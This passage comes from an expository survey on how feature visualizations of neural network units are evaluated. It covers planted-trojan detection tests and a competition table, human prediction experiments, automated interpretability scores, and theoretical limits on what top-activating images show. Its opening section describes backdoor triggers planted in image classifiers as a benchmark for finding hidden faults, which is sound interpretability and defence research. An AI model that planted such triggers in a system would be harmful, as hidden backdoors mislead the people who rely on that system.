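The team also tried CLIP as an automatic judge, but people did better and were more consistent.

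### What the planted triggers do not test

This test favours tools that search for patches, because the patch trojans work the same way. These tools also had extra information when a trojan worked on only one class of image, because they searched on images of that class, which activation maximization did not use. That affects only four of the 12 trojans, so it cannot explain the Fourier method's poor results on the other eight.

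An accurate picture can also fail to reveal a trojan. The cicada class still contained its original photographs, about 1,300 of them, along with roughly 900 fork images mislabelled as cicadas. The unit may well respond more strongly to cicadas than to forks, in which case a picture of a cicada correctly shows what activates it most but misses the forks. In the 2024 competition, Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximizing the class output tended to hide subtle features such as trojans behind stronger natural ones. They switched to a different objective, but the tendency remained visible in their pictures.

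A poor picture can still pass if it resembles the right option slightly more than the other seven. Casper and colleagues note that planted associations tend to be strong, so real faults may be much harder to find. They also say that failing the test is not necessarily strong evidence against a tool.

The competition had two challenges. The first was to beat the 49% record, which Yun and colleagues did with RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of one of the generator-based tools. The second was to identify four secret natural triggers by any means. Contestants had no list of options, so they could not pass by choosing the closest one.

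| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| TextCAVs | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Prototype Generation | Found | Found | Found | "Christmas tree" |
| FEUD | Found | "Basket" | Found | Found |
| SNAFUE | Found | "Barrel" | "White dog" | "Boxing gloves" |

TextCAVs produces words instead of pictures. It ranks concepts by how much more they affect the altered network than a normal ImageNet network. RFLA-Gen2 also compares the two networks. This comparison probably helped both entries, but people looking for an unknown fault in a real system may not have a clean copy for comparison.

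FEUD produced the most realistic images in the competition but missed the carrot trigger. Prototype Generation used very little prior knowledge to make its images and found one fewer trigger than the two best entries. According to the competition report, at least one tool has now helped people find each patch and natural-object trojan, but the style trojans are still hard to find.

### Judging samples and sums of filters

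Researchers designed most of these criteria for optimised images. Some also work for the other two methods in the 2009 comparison:

| Criterion | Sampled set | Linear combination |
|---|---|---|
| Activation and specificity | Yes, for each sample or on average | Yes, after fixing the contrast |
| Agreement between random starts | Only between whole sets | No, the picture never varies |
| Plausibility | Yes, for each sample | Unsuitable, since the sum need not look real |
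| FID | Yes | Only by pooling many units |
| Transfer | Only for units with a class label | Only for units with a class label |
| Planted feature | Yes | Yes, in principle |

Checking whether individual pictures from different random starts agree is useful only for optimised images. With sampling, two independent chains should produce similar sets of images, but any two images may differ. FID needs a set of images, so it cannot judge a single optimised one. Fel and colleagues therefore pooled pictures of 500 classes. Their FID describes the method's pictures as a group and doesn't show whether the picture of any one unit is accurate.

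A planted feature, such as a small mark added to some of the training digits, would have been a fair test for the 2009 comparison. But in a network trained without labels, the researcher would first have to find a hidden unit that had learned the mark. Planted-trigger tests avoid this difficulty because the trojan's target class identifies the output unit to examine. Pearce and colleagues also avoided it in their test with a single handwritten 1, because they had tied the digit to a known output.

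## Do the pictures help people predict what a unit does?

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has studied it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, expresses this as a number called explanation utility:

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

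These predictions can be checked by computing the unit's activation for the image, unlike the blind clarity ratings that Zhou and colleagues collected. Most experiments so far have tested activation maximization. Its pictures help people predict what a unit does, but ordinary photographs help more in the original version of the test.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test. A participant sees two new photographs, called queries. One activates the chosen unit strongly, and the other is among the images that activate it least. Beside them are nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant picks the query they think activates the unit more and rates their confidence from 1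 to 3. Guessing would be right half the time.

The units were channels of InceptionV1, and a channel's activation was its average over all positions. The references were either dataset examples or synthetic images made with the recipe from *Feature Visualization*, including its diversity term. For the weakly activating synthetic references, the search minimized the activation. In a third condition, participants saw no references.

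Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. They chose correctly 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic images and 92 ± 2% with photographs from the dataset (margins are two standard errors). Without references they were close to chance, so the synthetic images improved accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points. The photographs, which the team had included only as a baseline, added another ten. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds sooner on average.

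The second experiment had 23 participants and 80 units, 20 of which came from the first experiment, and varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, people were right 73 ± 4% of the time if it was a photograph and 64 ± 5% if it was synthetic (the paper's abstract gives 65%). With nine images of each kind, the scores were 91 ± 3% and 72 ± 4%. Photographs scored higher in all four layouts. The 72% for synthetic images is ten points lower than in the first experiment with the same layout, while the score for photographs barely changed. The reason is unclear because most of the units and participants were different, but the often-quoted 82% from the first experiment may be somewhat high.

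The 13 lay participants did about as well as the ten experts, with no significant difference between the groups. The team had hand-picked some units because their published pictures were easy to read. People did not score significantly higher on these units than on random ones with either type of reference, although pooling the two types gave a small but significant effect (p = 0.035). With nine hand-picked units and ten people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage.

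The averages hide large differences between units. For one unit, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images, but nine did with photographs. For another unit it was the other way round. A researcher who wants to understand a particular unit therefore has some reason to look at both kinds of image.

### Covering part of a photograph

A unit that detects feathers will have many birds among its dataset examples. Someone who sees these examples can correctly predict that a photograph of a bird will activate the unit more than one of a car, even if they wrongly believe that the unit detects beaks. Supporters of synthetic images argue that optimization avoids this problem by showing only what causes the activation.

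In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim by making both queries from the same photograph, which strongly activates the unit. A 90 × 90 pixel square covers part of each copy. In one copy it sits where it lowers the activation most, and in the other where it leaves the activation highest. Participants have to say which copy activates the unit more, and they can no longer do this just by recognising a bird.

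The main experiment had 50 online participants in each of five conditions and covered 18 units of InceptionV1. People who saw synthetic images were right 67 ± 4% of the time (68% in the abstract), against 60 ± 3% for people who saw no reference images. The other three conditions used photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Participants in these conditions were right 66% or 67% of the time. Every type of reference image improved accuracy significantly, but the differences between types were not significant.

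The synthetic images improved people's scores by only about seven percentage points. Even without reference images, people can often guess that hiding the main object will matter. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden would have scored 63%, and so would a rule based only on how much the covered pixels vary. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the two lead authors took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

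The team also repeated the original test online, with 130 people per condition.

| Test | Synthetic images | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, 10 people in the laboratory | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| The same layout, 23 people in the laboratory | 72% | 91% | – |
| One strongly activating reference | 64% | 73% | – |
| Two photographs, repeated online | 65% | 84% | – |
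| One photograph, partly covered | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Photographs lose their advantage when both queries show the same scene. This suggests that much of the advantage in the original test came from general resemblance between the references and the correct query, rather than from a better idea of what drives the unit. But the covering test is coarse, because the square takes up about 16% of the image. It may hide a dog's eyes and nose together, in which case knowing that only the eyes matter doesn't help the participant.

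### Newer synthetic images

MACO did better than the older recipe in a similar covering test. Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people and assigned each to one of four conditions: the *Feature Visualization* recipe, MACO with its transparency mask, MACO without it, or no pictures. The test used three networks, and each reference was a grid of four pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* reports results for 174 participants. Those who saw either version of MACO had significantly higher odds of choosing correctly than those who saw the older pictures. No group saw photographs, so it is still unknown whether MACO would do better than them.

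Studies of VITAL leave the same gap. In 2025 Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge how well pictures of hidden units matched photographs that strongly activate those units, and to describe generated images in words. VITAL did better than MACO, and it also did best in a separate test in which people chose between options. However, the matching task treats the photographs as the standard, so a picture could score well without adding anything to what a viewer could learn from the photographs.

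### Larger and newer networks

People might predict units more easily in better networks, for example because a larger network has room to give each feature its own unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. The team drew 84 units at random from each network and collected 30 people's answers for each unit, using the original choice between two photographs.

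The settings for synthetic images had been tuned on GoogLeNet, which could have put the other networks at a disadvantage. The team therefore adjusted the diversity term for each unit so that the images were as varied as possible while still activating the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. The team made no synthetic images for vision transformers because it considered the available method unsound.

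With dataset examples, people were right about 80% of the time on all nine networks. No network was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, and people scored slightly lower on the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. The team decided before the experiment that a gap of less than ten percentage points would not matter in practice, and found no practically relevant differences between the networks.

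Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs on every network where the team tested both, and their scores were generally low. The most promising exception was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations that can make a classifier fail. Its synthetic images were significantly more useful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, though still far less useful than photographs. The improvement fits the idea that such training removes some of the noise-like directions a search can exploit.

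People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had understood a synthetic image. Their confident answers were right more often than their hesitant ones on almost every network when they used photographs, but on two networks at most when they used synthetic images.

### Are photographs an unfair comparison?

In the original test, the reference photographs came from the same dataset as the queries and from the same extreme end of the unit's activations. In the first experiment, the strongly activating query ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000 images. The photographs next to it had similar ranks, whereas the synthetic images activated the unit about ten times as strongly as any of them. Their similarity to the queries arguably gives the photographs an advantage.

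Borowski and colleagues replied to the objection by arguing that the purpose of explaining a network is mainly to understand how it behaves on natural inputs, so natural queries are the right ones. They added that synthetic images are supposed to have the advantage of not being limited to the range of natural images, which should let them show more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, synthetic images should help people in this task.

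This is a good reason to use natural queries, but not extreme ones. The team chose extreme queries to make the task as easy as possible, and warned that the results might not hold for more ordinary activations. The team also tried stopping the search once a synthetic image activated the unit about as much as the photographs did. The resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful, so matching the activations would not have helped synthetic images.

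The 2023 study tested less extreme queries on two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same references but drew the queries from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and fell close to chance with synthetic images. The team tested the 95th and 85th percentiles only with photographs, because accuracy with synthetic images was already near chance.

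An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of the dataset does. The extreme queries therefore made both kinds of reference image look more useful, and switching to milder queries did not favour synthetic images. Part of the drop must come from the queries, because their two activations are closer together and the difference is harder to see whichever references are shown. The team checked that activations tail off smoothly without a separate peak at the top, which makes it less likely that the extreme references and the milder queries reflect different kinds of behaviour.

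### Getting the right answer by elimination

People can also choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to, by eliminating the query that looks like the weakly activating references. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants said they used this strategy, and the team was often surprised that people had found the correct image.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people can do by elimination alone. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which give almost no information about what activates it strongly. People should then have been right half the time, but were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

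The new baselines reverse the order of two networks from the 2023 study. ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, but ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own. Small differences between networks in the original test are therefore unreliable. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images is better supported, since Borowski and colleagues also found it when they showed only strongly activating reference images.

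Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that people cannot solve by elimination. In one, people click on the part of a new photograph where they think a feature is active. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the analysis covered 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median clicking score was 86 for ViT-B, a conventionally trained classifier, and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of similar size. DINOv2 had the lowest score, although people had given the most confident descriptions of its features.

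These results match the 2023 study's finding that newer models are not easier to understand, and the gap is larger here. They don't help in choosing between visualization methods, because every participant saw a MACO picture, nine photographs and maps of the active areas together.

### Replacing the participants with a program

The 2023 team estimated that testing people on GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) tried using LPIPS, an image-similarity measure, in place of human participants. Its results agreed with people's for the early layers of a ResNet-50 but were less accurate for later ones.

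Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used DreamSim, a similarity measure trained to match human judgments. For a query q, the program computes

Δ(q) = average similarity to the strongly activating references − average similarity to the weakly activating ones.

If q⁺ is the correct query and q⁻ the other one, the estimated probability of choosing correctly is

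p = sigmoid(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]),

where α is a constant that sets how quickly the program becomes confident. The machine interpretability score, or MIS, is the average of p over 20 pairs of queries for the same unit. Suppose that q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.3, Δ(q⁻) is −0.1, and the difference of 0.4 favours the correct answer.

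The team fitted α, the only free constant, to 5% of the units from the 2023 study. Across all the units in that study, the MIS correlated at 0.80 with the share of people who chose correctly. Only about 30 people had judged each unit, so the human scores are noisy, and the team estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach about 0.82. For averages over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98.

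Zimmermann and colleagues also checked the MIS on units that nobody had yet tested. In GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, and tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. This is stronger evidence than the first correlation, because the predictions came before the human answers.

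The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Average scores per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between networks came from a group of units with scores barely above chance. Scores tended to rise with layer width and with depth, apart from a drop near the end of the network.

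In a ResNet-50 that the team trained, the average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data and then declined while accuracy rose. The team suspects that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise.

The negative correlation with accuracy may depend on how interpretability is measured. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scored units by how clear, similar and varied their example images seem, and checked these scores in user studies. It found that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks were usually less interpretable, as were vision transformers.

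The program that computes the MIS only compares images and has no information about the unit, yet it predicts people's success almost as well as the noise allows. People probably solve the task largely by matching what looks alike, and photographs are easier to match to other photographs than synthetic images are. The program can also succeed by elimination. If q⁺ resembled both sets of references equally and q⁻ resembled the weak ones more by a margin of 0.4, the result would be the same as in the example above. A high MIS therefore means that the unit's strongest and weakest images are easy to tell apart, not necessarily that people can tell what the unit detects. Because the main results use dataset examples, they rank networks by how well photographs, rather than synthetic images, explain their units.

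### What this means for samples and sums of filters

None of these experiments included unit sampling or linear combinations, and apparently nobody has run the original test on either. The results still give some idea of how well the two techniques would do.

If pictures help people predict mainly by resembling the queries, samples should help more than optimized images. They are whole, typical inputs, and a set of them can show variety, which helped people in the second experiment. With a good image model, they might closely resemble photographs. Samples may also activate the unit only moderately, which could make them more useful for predicting moderate queries than the extreme references used so far. The average of the samples would probably help less than the set.

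Elimination would be harder with sampled images. The obvious way to get weakly activating references is to sample images with the unit held off, but a sparse unit is off for nearly every image, so those samples would look like a random selection from the dataset.

A linear combination gives only one picture, so the most comparable result is the 64% for a single synthetic image. Linear combinations would probably score lower in a deep image network because they ignore the nonlinear steps between the unit and the pixels. The weakly activating counterpart is the same picture with black and white swapped, so it adds no information.

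The covering test might suit linear combinations better, at least in a network like the 2009 one, where every pixel has its own weights. For a first-layer unit, blacking out part of a digit sets those pixels to zero and removes exactly their contribution to w·x, which a viewer can estimate from the filter. For a second-layer unit, the sum of filters would give a less accurate estimate. Testing this on the 2009 digit network would take little effort, since all three methods work on it and MNIST can supply the queries.

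## When does an image that strongly excites a unit misrepresent it?

Activation maximization and dataset examples both describe a unit by its strongest responses. People who see such an image tend to assume that the unit responds less and less as inputs look less like it. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020), a study of the units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, points out that this assumption could be wrong. A unit might behave differently at ordinary activations, or it might respond weakly to a second kind of input that the strongest images never show.

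An optimized image can misrepresent a unit by including patterns that never occur in photographs, while a photograph can mislead because it contains many things that have no effect on the unit.

### Comparing optimized images with photographs, layer by layer

In the worst case, a visualization is unrelated to how the unit responds to natural images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that networks can be built with this mismatch. They then looked for a similar one in an ordinary, unaltered network.

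If an optimized image for the "cat" unit shows why the unit responds to cats, it should excite roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. The team tested this on the output units of InceptionV1, because each of them has a known class. For every layer, the check works as follows:

1. Record the layer's activations for two images.
2. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists, which compares the order of the activations from weakest to strongest.
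3. Average this correlation over pairs of photographs of the same class (S_same), pairs of photographs of different classes (S_diff), and pairs made of a photograph and an optimized image for its class (S_opt).
4. Rescale the result to (S_opt − S_diff)/(S_same − S_diff).

The score is 1 if optimized images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if optimized images resemble them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if the average similarity to photographs of the class is 0.30 for other photographs of that class, 0.20 for photographs of other classes and 0.22 for optimized images, the score is 0.2.

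Geirhos and colleagues used ten random classes and made ten images for each with the recipe from *Feature Visualization*. They left out photographs the network misclassified. They compared only a sample of the possible pairs, because the largest layer has 802,816 values and a full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years.

The similarity score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Part of the rise follows from the method, because a search can excite an output unit only through the layers just below it.

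Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since an optimized image may have unusual colours or textures. But the scores are also low in layers that respond to parts of objects and other complex patterns, where Geirhos and colleagues expect a good visualization to match. They also tested whether any unfamiliar image would score as low, using two other photograph collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other much more than the optimized images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the low scores, though optimized images may be much further from ImageNet than either collection.

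The team concludes that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, but their check does not fully support this. The correlation includes every unit at every position, so it also reflects backgrounds, lighting and layout, which an optimized image need not reproduce. An image filled with cats' eyes could correctly show what excites the "cat" unit and still have a low correlation. The team also tested only the output units of one network, using one visualization recipe.

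A high score would not prove that an image is accurate either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where all the cows stand on grass. A realistic image of a cow on grass would pass the check, even though the unit doesn't respond to the cow. Real photographs pass automatically, so the check is likely to favour methods that use an image generator.

### What the two extremes guarantee

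Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ideal case in which the search finds the images with the highest and lowest possible activations and the viewer knows both values exactly. The viewer may then use any rule to predict the activation f(x) for a new image x with pixel values between 0 and 1.

One safe rule is always to guess halfway between the two known activations. The guess is never wrong by more than half the range. The team proved that, without further knowledge of the unit, no rule can guarantee anything better. Two units with a single pixel as input show why:

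f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x).

Both have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest value, 1, at x = 1, so their visualizations can be identical. At x = 0.5, however, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The viewer cannot even tell whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. (Both units are flat over half their range, but a very slight slope there would make the extremes unique and change little else.)

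A very small network can compute either function, so knowing that the unit belongs to a trained neural network doesn't help. Stronger assumptions help surprisingly little:

| What the viewer knows about the unit | What the extremes guarantee for other images |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| Its activation only rises, or only falls, as pixels get brighter | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
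| It is convex (curves only upwards) | The error can still be a quarter of the range |
| A limit on how fast its activation changes | Whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum, if the limit is strict enough |
| It is linear, with several pixels | Nothing better than the halfway guess, in the worst case |
| It is linear with one pixel, or constant | An exact prediction |

Activation maximization recovers a first-layer unit's filter under a different constraint, but when each pixel must stay between 0 and 1, the images for linear units show the signs of the weights and not their sizes. This is because the search pushes every pixel to its limit, however small its weight. For example, the units 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9 both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but for the image (1, 1), the first outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1.

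Fixing the norm of the image at ρ, as in the 2009 procedure, avoids this problem. For a linear unit b + w·x, the search ends at the image ρw/‖w‖, where the activation is b + ρ‖w‖. The lowest activation is b − ρ‖w‖. The image and these two activations determine w and b, so the viewer can predict the response to any other image. The viewer can't always do this for units in higher layers.

The theorems describe the worst case: for nearly every unit, there is another with the same extremes whose responses the viewer would predict wrongly. They do not establish how often training produces such pairs. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but leave open how likely they are. The theorems are therefore compatible with experiments in which people predicted responses better than chance. Those people may have been looking at favourable units,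 though they could not have known this in advance.

Under the theory, simpler units should be easier to interpret. To test this, the team started searches from strongly activating photographs for 84 InceptionV1 units and measured how sharply the gradient turned during the first steps. Units whose gradient turned less tended to be easier for people to predict (rank correlation −0.36). But the evidence for the theory is weak, because a second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with how easily people could predict the units.

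Dataset examples face the same limit. Two units can share their ten strongest photographs and still respond differently to other images.

### Super-stimuli

A super-stimulus is an input that produces a stronger response than the natural thing it resembles. Optimized images are often super-stimuli, as in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. But in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, Geirhos and colleagues found that some units responded slightly more to certain photographs than to the images optimized for them.

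*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) gives an example from a model of the human brain. TRIBE v2 predicts the activity that a brain scanner would record at each of about 20,000 points on the cortex while a person watches a video. One region of the cortex, the fusiform face area, responds more to faces than to other objects. Bladon and Bent searched for still images that would raise the average predicted activity in this region above the average for the rest of the cortex.

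The best optimized image produced a predicted response of +0.339, about four times the +0.080 produced by a photograph of a face. A line drawing of a face produced +0.039, and random noise produced −0.020.

All five searches for the face area produced features such as eyes, noses or mouths. With the same settings, searches for the first visual area produced small oriented edges, and searches for a motion area produced streaks. The method used no image generator that could have supplied a face, so the images are good evidence that the model associates facial features with the face area.

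The optimised images don't show how the model responds to typical faces, and a higher prediction doesn't make an image more face-like. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the prediction rose slightly, to +0.343, but the image gained a fine tinted texture over the face. They attribute the texture to the search exploiting quirks of the model. Among the greyscale images, the one with the highest prediction was not clearly the most face-like either.

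Bladon and Bent therefore recommend choosing representative images by eye, but the viewer's expectations can then influence the choice. They replaced one of the five published face images with the clearest face their method had produced, so the set looks more convincing than the results of five unselected searches would.

The factor of four is also rough because it comes from one photograph, and another portrait might have scored much higher. Nobody showed the images to people in a scanner, so the result concerns the model and may not hold for the brain.

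### What accompanies the cause in photographs

Dataset examples have the opposite weakness, because they show whatever usually accompanies the thing a unit detects. *Feature Visualization* gives examples from one layer of InceptionV1. One unit's top photographs suggest that it detects baseballs, but its optimized image suggests stripes. For three other units, the optimized images suggest snouts where the photographs suggest animal faces, a fluffy texture where they suggest clouds, and the sky where they suggest buildings.

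Suppose that a unit responds only to grass, whether or not a cow is present, and that 95% of the grass photographs in a dataset contain a cow. There is then a 63% chance (0.95⁹) that all nine of the unit's top photographs contain one. A longer list would eventually include grass without a cow, but a viewer who has already concluded that the unit responds to cows could easily take it for an exception. A search that starts from noise isn't driven to add a cow, because doing so wouldn't increase the unit's activation.

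*Feature Visualization* ranks the methods by how strongly they force images to look natural. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic and more connected to real use, but they also increase the risk of misleading correlations, which weak constraints avoid. Dataset examples are at the strong end, next to methods with a learned image model. An optimized image from a generator can therefore mislead in the same way as a photograph.

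Cammarata and colleagues found a clear case in their study of curve units, where many of the photographs that most strongly activated one unit showed clocks. To find out why, they computed how much each unit in the layer below contributed to the activation. When they visualized these contributions for particular photographs, they saw curves. A clock strongly activates the unit because it has a curved edge.

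Zhou and colleagues also object that a slight change in the cut-off can change which examples appear and what the feature seems to mean. In a two-dimensional toy model, they compared a strict cut-off with a method that weights examples by their activation. A small increase in the target activation changed the cut-off's selection 1.3 to 2.2 times as much as the weighted method's. But the increase moved only about 2% to 3% of the probability, so this is a much smaller problem than correlated causes.

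### One neuron, four collections of text

A unit can also appear to represent different things depending on the dataset its top examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that represents each sentence by 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron's activation and found the ten sentences that most activated that neuron in each of four datasets: questions from Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and online novels.

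Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection. The top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase.

To test how common this was, the annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Two people judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, against 14% of the random sets. The patterns were therefore real properties of the sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

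The team also sorted the sentences by random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of these sets, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning. Image networks may be less affected, since *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units do.

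Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to where the sentences lie in BERT's 768-dimensional space. Each collection occupies its own region, and a simple linear classifier can usually identify which collection a sentence comes from. Within each region, sentences with similar content lie close together. A collection's ten most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, and that topic can differ between collections even when the direction is the same.

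Annotators' habits also contribute. Some recorded almost three times as many patterns per set as others.

Combining the collections would not reliably reveal the problem. In 62% of the comparisons between two collections, all of the top ten sentences from one collection produced higher activations than any from the other. A combined top ten would then have included only sentences from the stronger collection, hiding the weaker collection's pattern.

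Some patterns held more widely. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single collection, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, but for only 1.9% in all four. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. They studied only one language model, mainly its last layer, and left whether images produce the same illusion to future work.

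### Units with several unrelated meanings

A unit's apparent meaning may also be incomplete because the unit has several meanings. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to multiple unrelated inputs. Their example is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They argue that these inputs share no subtle feature, because the optimized images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. *Feature Visualization* had listed cats, foxes and cars for the same unit, so even careful viewers may describe a unit's meanings differently.

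Olah and colleagues suggest that such units result from superposition, in which a network spreads a feature across many neurons. This presumably lets it represent more features than it has neurons. Superposition also makes the connections harder to interpret, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, a single weight represents 25 possible relationships.

A short list of top images can easily miss one of the things a unit responds to. Suppose that a unit's activations for 1,000 cat photographs follow a bell curve around 10, and those for 1,000 car photographs follow one around 7, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ninth-strongest cat photograph will have an activation of about 12.4. A car photograph would need an activation more than five standard deviations above the car average to match it, so the top nine images will almost certainly all be cats. Yet about 160 of the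 car photographs have an activation above 8, and these activations could have a large effect on the network's output.

A single optimized image can leave out the cars for a similar reason. Varied starting points or a diversity term help only if the search can find an image of cars that strongly activates the unit.

A unit can also look meaningless because it responds to several concepts. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a direction that combines ten concepts equally. The ten sentences that activate it most might include one example of each concept, so a viewer would see no pattern.

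Sampling images at every level of activation is the direct way to check whether a unit responds to things its strongest images don't show. For one curve unit, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images without seeing their activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, curves in the wrong orientation and unrelated images. Strong activations nearly always went with curves. But the unit was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that activated it weakly had no obvious curve.

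*Curve Detectors* estimates how much the weak responses matter by multiplying each activation level by how often it occurs, a × p(a), which gives that level's share of the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total. The paper attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that trigger the unit by mistake, and some of the images labelled unrelated did turn out to contain faint curves. This explanation is plausible, but the remaining 45% is large enough that the unit could also respond weakly to something other than curves, which no top-ranked image would show.

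### What defenders say

Defenders of optimized images accept many of these problems but argue that the images provide causal evidence that photographs cannot. According to Olah and colleagues, everything in an optimized image is there because it made the neuron fire more. Researchers can then use dataset examples to test whether the neuron behaves the same way in practice and whether it responds to anything else.

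The causal argument is sound for a plain search, but weaker when a generator, a diversity term or another constraint adds content to the image. People may also misread which part of the image matters. In Zimmermann and colleagues' covering test, optimized images helped people no more than photographs did.

Researchers can use optimized images to make predictions and then test them. The images for curve units suggested that each unit prefers curves of a particular orientation, so the team drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and radius. The drawings that excited the units most matched the optimized images, and some raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset. Angles excited the units less, but the response grew as the team rounded the angles into curves. When the team rotated photographs, one unit gradually stopped responding and the unit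 for the next orientation started to respond.

Any of these tests could have contradicted the interpretation, and together they make a much stronger case than the images alone. They also showed, as the images had not, that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations. Curves are easy to draw, but a similar test on a unit that seems to detect dogs' heads would take much more work. Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model to produce heads at different angles.

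Critics and defenders of feature visualization both see limits in it. *Feature Visualization* warns that the method will never give a completely satisfactory understanding on its own, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis. The two sides disagree mainly about how much an optimized image and a set of dataset examples prove together. For the dog unit, Olah and colleagues consider the combination quite a strong argument, while Geirhos and colleagues warn that even the combination may be unreliable. When we study the unit's strongest responses, the optimized image can reveal that a background in the photographs is irrelevant, and the photographs can reveal that a texture in the optimized image is artificial. But both could miss something else that excites the dog unit moderately.
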